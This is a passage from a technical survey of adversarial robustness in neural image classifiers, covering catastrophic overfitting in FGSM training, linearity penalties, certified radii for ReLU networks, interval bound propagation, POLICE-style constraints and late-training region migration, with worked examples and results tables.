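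They attribute the benefit of a random start to shorter perturbations, for which the first-order approximation is more accurate. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and the recommended settings, a random start followed by the FGSM step and clipping produces a perturbation whose average length is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 7/255. FGSM without a random start reached 45.35% adversarial accuracy with a step of 7/255, compared with 45.60% with a random start. With the full step of 8/255 and no random start, it reached 36.35%. In all three cases they stopped training before adversarial accuracy collapsed.

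Shorter steps leave the outer part of the neighbourhood untested, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign, which adds a penalty to FGSM training:

1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) )

where η is a random perturbation within the allowed range. Unlike CURE's penalty, this one depends only on the directions of the gradients and not on their lengths. It needs no search, but differentiating the gradients makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, without stopping training early.

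| Training method | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign helps only where training would otherwise collapse. Two-step PGD does not collapse at 8/255, and adding GradAlign to it makes no clear difference. GradAlign also made no clear difference on ImageNet at 4/255, where FGSM training reached 30.6% without it and 30.5% with it. If gradient alignment caused robustness directly, increasing it should have helped in these cases too. The results fit better with the view that alignment keeps the training attack accurate, and training on accurate attacks produces robustness.

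Linear classifiers support the same conclusion. With two classes, the gradient of a linear classifier's loss always lies along its weight vector, and for a fixed label it points in the same direction everywhere, so its alignment is exactly 1. This is true of Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of 3s and 7s, yet FGSM fooled it on 99% of digits.

Under AutoAttack, FGSM with GradAlign reached 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. FGSM from a random start reached 42.80% at 8/255. All three scores are lower than under PGD, but the two at 8/255 fell by similar amounts, so GradAlign's advantage does not seem to come from masking.

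Penalties on other quantities can also prevent the collapse. At 8/255, FGSM training reached 47.25% with CURE's penalty and 46.69% with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. At 16/255, CURE's penalty gave 25.38%, while the gradient penalty gave 13.64%, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points between runs.

### Penalising the linearity error in single-step training

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) uses a penalty like Qin and colleagues'. Li and Yu found that the average linearity error over the training set jumps when FGSM training collapses but remains negligible throughout training with TRADES. Their method, SEAT, therefore adds the linearity error to both the training loss and the quantity that the training attack maximises. It avoids a longer search by estimating the error at the end of a single step.

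Their theoretical justification is weak. It equates the change in loss under an FGSM step with the change predicted by the gradient, on the grounds that the perturbation is small. But the two changes diverge during catastrophic overfitting, even though the perturbation stays the same size.

The experiments give better support. Li and Yu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and reported the following adversarial accuracies. The second version of SEAT includes flooding, which stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level. Each training time is their minutes per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs.

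| Training method | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 45.1% | 41.5% | 39 |
| GradAlign | 46.8% | 44.1% | 99 |
| SEAT | 49.6% | 44.3% | 45 |
| SEAT with flooding | 50.9% | 45.8% | 45 |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 43.9% | 43.4% | 540 |
| TRADES, ten steps | 49.0% | 46.4% | 1,320 |

SEAT with flooding beats TRADES under PGD and falls slightly short of it under AutoAttack, with about 3% of the training time. Without flooding, SEAT is almost level with GradAlign under AutoAttack. Both versions of SEAT lose more than 5 percentage points between PGD and AutoAttack, while TRADES loses 2.6, even though linearity should make a simple attack nearly as good as a complicated one. A small linearity error at the end of one step evidently doesn't rule out harmful points elsewhere. SEAT also uses a different loss for its training attack, so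 the linearity penalty may not account for all of its gain over plain FGSM.

ELLE, introduced by Rocamora and colleagues in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting* (2023), measures the error without computing a gradient at the image. As Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe it, the method picks two random points in the neighbourhood and a third point on the line between them. It then compares the loss at the third point with the value that a straight line between the other two would give, and averages the squared difference:

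( αℓ(x + η₁) + (1 − α)ℓ(x + η₂) − ℓ(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂) )²

where η₁ and η₂ are random perturbations and α is a random number between 0 and 1. If we apply this formula to the tent function itself, with endpoints 0.8 and 1.2 and α = ½, the straight line gives 0.8 and the true value is 1, so the squared error is 0.04. Evaluating the formula takes three values of the loss, and minimising it does not involve differentiating a gradient, which is the slow part of GradAlign. It is an average over random points, however, while γ is a maximum, so it can be small even if the loss bends sharply in the one direction an attacker would choose.

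### Whether linearity is necessary

*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) reports that, in experiments with a simple network, high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. Evidence from a simple network is limited, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet results point in a similar direction. When they trained a ResNet-50 with FGSM at 2/255 and 4/255, gradient alignment declined gradually without catastrophic overfitting.

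Whether collapse occurs on ImageNet may depend on the network and the length of training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs using FGSM from a random start, and it collapsed after about 43 epochs. At epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps.

### Linearity errors of robust ImageNet models

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin Transformer by penalising only the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries at unperturbed images, with no attack or linearity penalty. This sum times ε is the largest possible value of the gradient term in Qin and colleagues' inequality. They compared the model with adversarially trained and ordinarily trained ones, using ELLE's error on 10,000 validation images and AutoAttack at 4/255.

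| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack | Average linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 3.55 × 10⁻³ |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The errors of the two robust models are about two orders of magnitude below the error of the ordinary one. ELLE squares the gap between the loss and the straight line, so the gap is only about 14 to 21 times smaller. The error also depends on the scale of the loss, and the robust models have much smaller gradients. Curvature divided by the length of the gradient does not depend on that scale. It was around 10,000 for the ordinary model and just over 2 for both robust models, so their losses are straighter relative to their slopes.

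These differences do not show that linearity caused the robustness, since neither robust model was trained with a linearity penalty. The gradient penalty targets the first term of the inequality, and the linearity error fell along with it. The two robust models had almost the same gradient length and relative curvature at unperturbed images, yet their adversarial accuracies differed by 4.5 percentage points. Along the path to an attacked image, both the gradient and the relative curvature grew more in the model with the gradient penalty. Measuring only at the unperturbed image can therefore miss curvature that matters within the attacker's range.

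The robustness of the model with the gradient penalty does not seem to be an artefact of weak attacks. Doubling the number of steps in most parts of AutoAttack raised its success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Images designed to fool the adversarially trained model left the gradient-penalty model with 63.59% accuracy, compared with 54% under a direct PGD attack. If the gradient-penalty model had mainly masked its gradients, the transferred images might have been more effective than direct attacks.

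The gradient penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 trained with it had 30.00% accuracy under AutoAttack with GeLU but 6.82% with ReLU, and the ReLU network's accuracy without an attack also fell to 16.94%. With adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64% with GeLU and 31.60% with ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that a ReLU network's gradient jumps between linear regions, so gradient descent cannot reliably reduce a penalty on that gradient.

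They also trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image. This penalty restricts the gradient's direction but not its length or the linearity error, yet it raised adversarial accuracy from 0% to 35.02%. A method can therefore produce substantial robustness without directly penalising either term of the inequality.

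## Proving robustness inside a single linear region

Qin and colleagues' inequality gives no guarantee for a real network, because they can only estimate γ. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, γ is exactly zero for every class score, and a formula gives the distance to the decision boundary. A proof can then rule out any successful attack within a certain distance of the input.

### The certified radius

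Suppose the network assigns an input x to class c. Within the linear region around x, each class score is an affine function, so the difference between the scores of c and another class k is affine too. If a_c and a_k are the slopes of the two scores, this difference can fall no faster than ‖a_c − a_k‖ per unit of distance, and it reaches zero at a distance of

(f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖a_c − a_k‖

The smallest of these values over all other classes k is the distance to the decision boundary, as long as the nearest boundary point lies inside the region. This distance formula doesn't apply beyond the region's edge, because the slopes change there. The distance to that edge is the smallest ratio of pre-activation to gradient norm over all neurons, according to Hanin and Rolnick's formula.

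Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, prove that the smaller of the two distances is a certified radius: no shorter perturbation can change the answer. If the decision boundary is closer than the region's edge, the certified radius is also the length of the shortest successful perturbation. For an attacker who may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, the same result holds with the sum of absolute values in place of the norm in both denominators.

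Take a network with two inputs that answers "yes" when

s = 10 − 3·ReLU(x₁) − 4·ReLU(x₂)

is positive. Its region edges are the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.

| Quantity | At A = (1, 1) | At B = (−0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score s | 3 | 6 |
| Slope of s | (−3, −4), norm 5 | (0, −4), norm 4 |
| Score divided by norm | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Distance to the region's edge | 1 | 0.1 |
| Certified radius | 0.6 | 0.1 |
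| True distance to the decision boundary | 0.6 | 1.26 |

At A the certificate is exact. At B the first formula gives 1.5, which is too large, because a small move to the right switches on the first neuron and makes the score fall faster. The certified radius of 0.1 is correct, but it is less than a tenth of the true distance.

Unlike γ, the certified radius does not change when all the scores are multiplied by 100, because the score difference and the slope difference grow by the same factor. However, the radius shrinks as the number of neurons grows. In the random network with 200,000 hidden neurons discussed earlier, an attacker typically needs a step of length 1 or 2 to change the answer, but the nearest region edge, which limits the radius, is only about 0.000006 away.

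### Training for large regions and margins

To get useful certificates, Croce and colleagues enlarge the regions during training. Let d_B be the distance from a training input to its region's edge and d_D the distance to the decision boundary by the formula above, counted as negative if the network misclassifies the input. They add to the loss a multiple of

max(0, 1 − d_B/t_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/t_D)

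where t_B and t_D are target distances. The penalty is zero once both distances reach their targets. In practice they average each term over several of the nearest hyperplanes and gradually reduce that number, because moving only one hyperplane at a time makes training slow.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The table gives results for small convolutional networks on 1,000 test images, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The last row shows an earlier method by Wong and Kolter, which minimises a provable upper bound on the loss under attack.

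| Training method | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 0% | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Large regions and margins | 94.0% | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Large regions and margins, with adversarial training | 96.4% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 95.6% | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |

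Croce and colleagues computed these certificates with Wong and Kolter's bound and an exact solver, rather than with the single-region formula, which gives slightly weaker bounds. The solver tries the possible on and off states of the neurons. Large regions help because most neurons then keep the same state throughout the attacker's range. On an ordinary MNIST network, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes and certified almost none of 1,000 images. On networks trained to have large regions, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of them.

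To separate the effect of region size from that of the margin, Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the margin term and compared them with networks trained with both terms. With a single hidden layer on MNIST, the proven lower bound on the perturbation length needed to fool the network averaged 0.35 with the margin term alone and 0.69 with both terms. The shortest perturbations that an attack found averaged 1.69 in both cases. Across six comparisons, adding the region term always raised the proven bound, but it raised the length found by the attack in only three. The region term therefore made robustness easier to prove, but there was no consistent evidence that it made the networks more robust.

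The single-region formula is most useful when it is exact, meaning that it gives the shortest successful perturbation. On German traffic signs, it was exact for 99.97% of test images with one fully connected network, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training. For convolutional networks, it was exact for fewer than 0.1% of images on every dataset listed. Croce and colleagues also used the exact values to check the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong method of searching for short perturbations. On 18.5% of the traffic signs, the attack returned a perturbation at least 10% longer than the shortest one.

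### Training for stable derivatives

People often explain a network's output by its gradient at the input, but this explanation is unreliable if a tiny change in the input changes the gradient. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, therefore enlarge linear regions and certify the radius within which the gradient stays constant, which is the distance to the region's edge. They stress that a stable gradient can be large, so their certificate does not rule out adversarial examples.

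Maximising the smallest ratio of pre-activation to gradient norm directly makes training difficult. Their method, ROLL, splits the ratio into two penalties and averages them over many neurons:

‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|)

where z is a neuron's pre-activation. The first part keeps its gradient small and the second pushes z away from zero. The table gives their results for a four-layer network on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

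| Training method | Accuracy | Median distance to the region's edge | Largest distance | Regions containing test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, weaker | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, stronger | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median distance grows about 15-fold at equal accuracy and 50-fold when accuracy is one percentage point lower. The largest median is still only about a tenth of the radius of 0.3 that Croce and colleagues used for Euclidean perturbations on MNIST. In the network with 97% accuracy, some regions contain visually similar digits of different classes, such as 1s and 7s.

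The effect was much weaker on a larger model, an 18-layer residual network that took photographs of about 270,000 numbers each. The certificates required too much computation at this size, so Lee and colleagues instead searched for the largest change in the gradient near each image. ROLL reduced the median of this change by about 6%, with almost no effect on accuracy.

### Certificates that span many regions

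Later methods certify more inputs by dropping the requirement that the neighbourhood fit inside one region. The most successful use interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range of possible values for every neuron, layer by layer. If an attacker can change each coordinate of B by up to 0.5, then x₁ lies between −0.6 and 0.4, so ReLU(x₁) lies between 0 and 0.4, and ReLU(x₂) lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The score is therefore at least 10 − 1.2 − 6 = 2.8, and the answer stays "yes". The same calculation certifies changes of up to 0.9, which is the true limit, while the single-region certificate covers changes of only up to 0.1.

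IBP is exact here only because each neuron depends on a different input. In general, the ranges it computes are too wide, and the excess grows quickly with depth. Certified training methods compensate by training the network to have tight IBP bounds, and they often also use adversarial attacks to guide training.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared such methods after tuning them all the same way. At the attack sizes in Croce and colleagues' table, the highest certified accuracies were 98.52% on MNIST and 64.41% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is about the same as the accuracy that Croce and colleagues' network trained with both methods reached without an attack, but some of the gain probably comes from a larger network.

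The network with 64.41% certified accuracy had 78.82% accuracy without an attack, compared with 91.27% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Adversarial training gave 88.67% without an attack and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network can thus resist AutoAttack on most images and still be practically impossible to certify. Mao and colleagues also found that certified networks have a less fragmented loss surface, although IBP does not require the neighbourhood to lie in a single linear region.

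More recent work shows that these comparisons depend heavily on tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each method to find the full range of combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy it could achieve. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their settings for two leading methods beat earlier results, including those of Mao and colleagues, on both measures. They conclude that recent progress has been smaller than claimed, especially for larger perturbations, and that no method is best across the whole range.

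### Forcing a region to be linear

Balestriero and LeCun's method, POLICE, ensures that one convex region, which the user describes by its vertices (corners), lies inside a single linear region. The training penalties above encourage large linear regions but do not ensure that any particular neighbourhood lies inside one.

The proof relies on the fact that an affine function that is non-negative at every vertex of a convex region is non-negative throughout it. The pre-activations of the first layer are affine in the input. If each has the same sign at all vertices, no neuron in that layer switches within the region, so the layer's output is affine there. The same reasoning then applies to each later layer in turn.

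To make the signs agree, POLICE passes the vertices through the network along with the training data. At each layer it does the following:

1. Compute every neuron's pre-activation at every vertex.
2. For each neuron, choose the sign that most vertices have, counting a tie as positive.
3. Find the vertex furthest on the wrong side, and shift the neuron's bias just enough to bring that vertex to zero.
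4. Apply the shifted layer to both the vertices and the data, and pass the results to the next layer.

For example, take the square around B whose corners are 0.3 away from it in each coordinate. The first neuron's pre-activation is x₁, which is −0.4 at two corners and 0.2 at the other two. The tie counts as positive, so POLICE adds 0.4 to the bias. The second neuron is positive at all four corners and needs no shift. On the square, the score is now

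10 − 3(x₁ + 0.4) − 4x₂ = 8.8 − 3x₁ − 4x₂

The certified radius at B rises from 0.1 to 0.3, but the true distance to the decision boundary falls from 1.26 to 1.02. The constraint makes robustness at B easier to prove but reduces the robustness itself. In real training, the shifts are part of every forward pass, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to compensate. After training, the final shifts are folded into the biases and add no computation.

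An affine score can still change sign inside the chosen region, so POLICE alone does not make the answer constant there. The user would also have to constrain the slope or the scores at the vertices. Balestriero and LeCun test the method on classification and regression tasks with two inputs, and measure how much it slows training. They report neither adversarial accuracy nor error on new data. Humayun and colleagues cite the paper in 2024 for the statement that robustness and generalisation depend on local linearity, but it provides only a tool for creating local linearity, so it gives no evidence for that statement.

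### The number of vertices

POLICE takes time proportional to the number of vertices of the region. If each pixel may change by up to a fixed amount, the region is a box with 2^d vertices, where d is the number of pixels. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶ vertices.

Balestriero and LeCun point out that a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, has only d + 1 vertices in d dimensions, and they measured slow-downs of 1.4 to 6.6 times using simplices. But a simplex fits badly around a box or a ball. In 784 dimensions, a regular simplex with vertices at distance 1 from its centre contains a ball of radius only 1/784. A cross-polytope with vertices at the same distance has two on each axis, or 1,568 in total, and contains a ball of radius 1/28. To enclose all pixel changes of up to 8/255, its vertices would have to be 24.6 from the image along each axis, although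 pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The proof would then require the network to be linear over a far larger region than the attacker can reach.

Checking an existing region avoids this problem, because Croce and colleagues' formula gives the largest box inside it without listing vertices. POLICE could in principle use the same formula to compute its bias shifts for a box, since each layer's pre-activations are affine on the box once the earlier layers are affine there.

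### Protecting one class of digits

In their 2023 workshop paper, Humayun and colleagues adapt POLICE to robustness. They place vertices around a training image and shift the biases until the output neuron has the same sign at every vertex. They can also constrain the earlier layers. According to their theorem, a binary classifier is robust within distance ε of x if x lies in a polytope whose vertices are all more than ε from x and the classifier assigns the same class to all of them.

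The theorem needs stronger conditions because a network can give the same output at every vertex and a different one between them. The tent classifier outputs "no" at 0.4 and 1.6, which are each 0.6 from x = 1, but "yes" in between, and its output changes only 0.5 from x. Constraining every layer rules out this case, because the network is then affine between the vertices. Even then, the guarantee covers only the polytope. An equilateral triangle whose corners are at distance 1 from its centre has sides only 0.5 from the centre, and this gap widens with dimension.

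The experiment used a five-layer MNIST network with 64 neurons per layer, for which 9s were the easiest digits to attack. The network was fine-tuned for three epochs with a constraint that used 50 vertices at distance 1 around each training image of a 9, then for two more epochs without the constraint. For comparison, the same original network was fine-tuned for five epochs with attacked 9s. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

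| Fine-tuning method | All digits, no attack | 9s, no attack | 9s, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.88% | 97.52% | 28.34% |
| Linear constraints | 90.18% | 99.81% | 86.81% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 97.05% | 98.91% | 72.25% |
| Adversarial training with ten-step PGD | 96.83% | 99.11% | 82.95% |

The constraints give the highest adversarial accuracy on 9s, but this empirical result doesn't guarantee robustness. Fifty vertices span at most 49 of the 784 dimensions, so their polytope contains no ball of any size, and the theorem requires more than 784 vertices. The last two epochs could also have undone whatever the constraints enforced.

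Part of the gain may come from the network predicting "9" more readily, which would make its predictions of "9" harder to change but cause more mistakes on other digits. About a tenth of the test images are 9s, so accuracy on the other digits must have fallen from about 97.9% to 89.1%. The paper doesn't report adversarial accuracy for those digits, which would show how much of the gain comes from this bias.

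The workshop paper therefore adds a real measurement of robustness to the tool, but it does not isolate the effect of linearity, because the constraints also move the decision boundary. In its example with a single digit, constraining only the decision boundary was enough to defeat the attack. The generalisation gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 2.12 to 1.10 percentage points, but only because training accuracy fell from 100% to 91.28%, a larger drop than in test accuracy.

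### Several regions at once

The workshop method also requires all constrained neighbourhoods to share the same signs. If two regions have the same activation pattern, the network is affine on both and on everything between them. Constraining every layer around every 9 would therefore force the network to be affine over the convex hull of these images, the smallest convex set containing them.

*mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) avoids this by giving each region its own activation pattern. Shifting biases is then no longer enough. Suppose a neuron computes wx + b with w > 0, and should be positive for x between 0 and 1 and negative between 2 and 3. The first condition requires b ≥ 0 and the second b ≤ −3w, which cannot both hold when w is positive. Changing the weight as well, for example to w = −1 with b = 1.5, gives the required signs. For each layer, mPOLICE looks for the smallest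 change to the weights and biases that produces the chosen signs. If two regions end up with identical patterns, it flips the signs of a few neurons for one of them.

Enforcing the guarantee reduces accuracy. When Ataei and colleagues trained a network to approximate sin(x) and constrained it on two intervals, its mean squared error outside those intervals rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072. Enforcement added roughly 5% to 25% to training time in their classification and regression examples, and the overhead grew rapidly with depth. All of their tasks have one or two inputs and at most a few regions, and none measures robustness to attack. Protecting a whole image dataset this way would require a separate pattern for each of tens of thousands of neighbourhoods, each with the vertex problem described above.

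## The movement of linear regions away from the data late in training

The methods in the previous section enlarge linear regions by adding a penalty or a constraint to training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun et al.) reports that ordinary training can have a similar effect if it continues long after the network has fitted its training data. The paper uses this effect to explain late gains in test accuracy and robustness.

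### Grokking and delayed robustness

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after a network has reached almost zero error on its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 in small transformers that learned modular addition. Other researchers later produced it in different networks, for example by making the starting weights unusually large.

In most networks, test accuracy rises along with training accuracy, so grokking doesn't occur on the test set. Humayun and colleagues asked whether such networks still improve late in training on other inputs. Throughout training, they measured accuracy on test images attacked with PGD, using 10 steps, or 100 on MNIST, and limits on the change to each pixel ranging from 0.03 to 0.20. In several settings, this adversarial accuracy rose long after test accuracy had levelled off, which they call delayed robustness.

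A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to gain adversarial accuracy after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps, this almost equalled its test accuracy. A four-layer fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images also began to improve after about 10,000 steps. Each step used 200 images, so by then the network had seen every image about 2,000 times. With its starting weights multiplied by eight, this network's test accuracy and adversarial accuracy both rose late in training.

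They also trained a small 12-layer GPT to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text. Here the attack changed the vectors that represent characters inside the network by up to 0.03 per entry. Someone typing text could not make such changes, so this result is a poor guide to attacks on language models in use.

### Counting boundaries near an input

To find out what changes inside the network, Humayun and colleagues measure local complexity by counting the region boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of an input x:

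1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another. In each direction, place one point on either side of x at a distance r, usually 0.005. These 50 points are the corners of a small frame around x.
2. Compute every first-layer neuron's pre-activation at all the corners.
3. Count the neurons that are positive at some corners and negative at others. The boundary where such a neuron switches must pass through the frame.
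4. Apply the activation function, pass the corners to the next layer and repeat. The sum of the counts over all layers is the local complexity at x.

The two-input network from the previous section has region edges at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. With r = 0.2 and directions along the axes, the corners around B = (−0.1, 1) are (0.1, 1), (−0.3, 1), (−0.1, 1.2) and (−0.1, 0.8). Only the first neuron's sign differs between corners, so the local complexity at B is 1. At A = (1, 1) it is 0.

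The count can miss boundaries in later layers because it uses only the corners of each frame. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes f(x) − 0.5, where f is the tent function, and the corners are 0.4 and 1.6. The neuron switches on at 0.5 and off at 1.5, but the count misses both boundaries because the neuron is negative at both corners. Small frames reduce this problem, since the layers distort them less. On a three-layer MNIST network, the count followed a similar curve during training to that of SplineCam, a program that computes the linear regions exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space.

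A frame with r = 0.005 is tiny compared with the distance an attack can move an image. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves it by 1.66, more than 300 times the distance from the image to a corner of the frame. In 3,072 dimensions, random directions are also nearly parallel to any given boundary, so a typical frame detects a first-layer boundary only if the boundary is within about 0.0002 of the image. Larger frames generally gave similar curves, but even when the count is low, most of the attacker's range remains unexamined.

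### The three phases

Humayun and colleagues describe three phases in the average local complexity near the data:

- **First descent.** The count falls soon after training starts. This phase is missing when the starting weights are very large.
- **Ascent.** The count rises near both training and test inputs, generally until the network fits its training data.
- **Second descent.** The count falls again near the training and test inputs.

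During the second descent, the count also fell around random points, so the boundaries between linear regions had to be gathering outside the frames. SplineCam images of a slice through three MNIST training images showed these boundaries concentrating around the decision boundary. The team calls this movement region migration.

In the MNIST network with enlarged starting weights, after 95,381 steps, two windows near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two windows of the same size away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. The slopes were steepest near the decision boundary. In all the experiments, the second descent began before the late rise in test or adversarial accuracy.

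### What brings migration forward or prevents it

Humayun and colleagues varied the network and its training to see when delayed robustness appeared.

| Change | Network and data | Delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
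| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Depth from 6 to 12 layers | GPT, Shakespeare | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalisation added | ResNet18 and a plain convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

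Adding depth or width, which raises a network's potential expressivity, made local complexity near the data fall sooner. This agrees with Gamba and colleagues' finding that wider networks became more nearly linear around training images. Training on random labels prolonged the ascent, presumably because the network had more to memorise. The effect of weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, is less clear. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, some amounts made migration happen earlier and others delayed it.

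Batch normalisation is the most important exception, because most modern convolutional networks use it. Suppose a neuron has pre-activations of 3, 4 and 5 on the three images in a batch, so it is on for all of them. Batch normalisation first subtracts their average, which gives −1, 0 and 1, and the neuron's boundary now runs through the middle of the data. This shift minimises the average squared distance from the data to the boundary.

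The network then adds a learned shift, which could move the boundary away again, so this argument explains a tendency but doesn't rule out migration. The local complexity of a ResNet18 with batch normalisation kept rising on ImageNet, with no second descent. The "always" in the paper's title therefore doesn't apply to many of the networks people use.

### Expressivity and local linearity after migration

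Region migration connects expressivity and local linearity, the two factors that Humayun and colleagues say determine robustness and generalisation. Potential expressivity stays the same because the architecture does not change, but realised expressivity falls near the data and rises near the decision boundary. The linear regions around the data grow, so the local linearity error γ of the scores is zero out to a larger radius.

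A function of one input shows why this need not make a classifier more robust. The function g equals −1 up to 1 − w, rises linearly to 1 at 1 + w, and stays at 1 after that. The classifier answers "no" when g is negative and "yes" when it is positive. The training inputs are 0, labelled "no", and 2, labelled "yes". Reducing w from 1.1 to 0.1 leaves each kink farther from its nearest training input and closer to the decision boundary, which stays at 1.

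| Quantity | w = 1.1 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the kinks | −0.1 and 2.1 | 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Kinks within 0.2 of x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| γ at x = 0, radius 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| γ at x = 0, radius 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Steepest slope | 0.91 | 10 |
| Distance from x = 0 to the decision boundary | 1 | 1 |
| PGD from x = 0, allowance 1.05 | Finds an error | Does not move |

The function becomes exactly linear close to x = 0, but the predicted class still changes at x = 1, so the classifier is no more robust than before. γ increases over the attacker's full range. PGD now fails because the gradient at x = 0 is zero and only one random start in 14 lands where the attack could succeed. Region migration can therefore cause gradient masking, which a researcher using PGD could mistake for delayed robustness. Robustness improves only if the decision boundary moves away from the data, which local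 complexity does not measure.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The evidence that the migration of linear regions causes robustness is correlational. Humayun and colleagues used interventions that shifted the timing of migration and robustness together, which could happen if migration causes robustness or if something else causes both. They did not move the regions directly while keeping the rest of training the same.

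A piecewise linear function approximates a curved one best when its kinks are where the curve bends most, which for a classifier is near the decision boundary. This suggests where the kinks should end up, but the team says it is unclear why they move there so late. Patel and Montúfar study the late drop in local complexity theoretically, using their own definition of the term.

Other explanations of grokking do not involve linear regions. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) considers the parameter settings with low training loss and those with low validation loss. The two sets overlap only partly, so training can first reach settings that have low loss only on the training data. Cross-entropy is still above zero for correctly classified examples, so training continues to change the parameters and may later reach the overlap. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*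 (2026) lists shifts in linear regions as one of several proposed explanations.

Ten steps of PGD are also too weak a test to show that ordinary training brings a ResNet18's adversarial accuracy close to its test accuracy at 0.03 or more. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had 0% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, or about 0.03. If the result held, ordinary training might compete with methods designed for robustness.

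Long training with cross-entropy also makes gradient masking more likely. The loss keeps falling as the scores grow, and large scores can make its gradient vanish, as Croce and Hein found in a published defence. The training method in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) made networks resistant to standard gradient attacks, but one of these networks had only 0.20% accuracy under the AutoAttack component whose loss ignores the scale of the scores. Humayun and colleagues report one check with AutoAttack, and adversarial accuracy also rose during grokking there. This supports a late gain in robustness in one setting, but doesn't confirm the size of the gains measured with PGD elsewhere.

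### Jacobian alignment

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, look for the cause of grokking in the slopes of the linear regions. Within a region, the network computes Ax + b, where A is the Jacobian. They call a network Jacobian-aligned at x if every row of A is a multiple of x. Small changes at right angles to x then do not affect the scores.

Alignment provably minimises the training loss if b is zero and the norm of A has a fixed limit at every training input. Each row of A is the sum of a multiple of x and a remainder at right angles to x. The remainder uses up part of the allowed norm but adds nothing to the score at x, so the loss is lower if the whole norm goes into the multiple of x.

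A second theorem, on robustness, assumes that b is zero and A has rank one, so that all rows of A are multiples of one vector v. The answer then changes only when v·x changes sign, which takes a perturbation of length v·x/‖v‖. This length is largest when v points in the same direction as x. It then equals the length of x, so an attacker would have to erase the image completely to change the answer.

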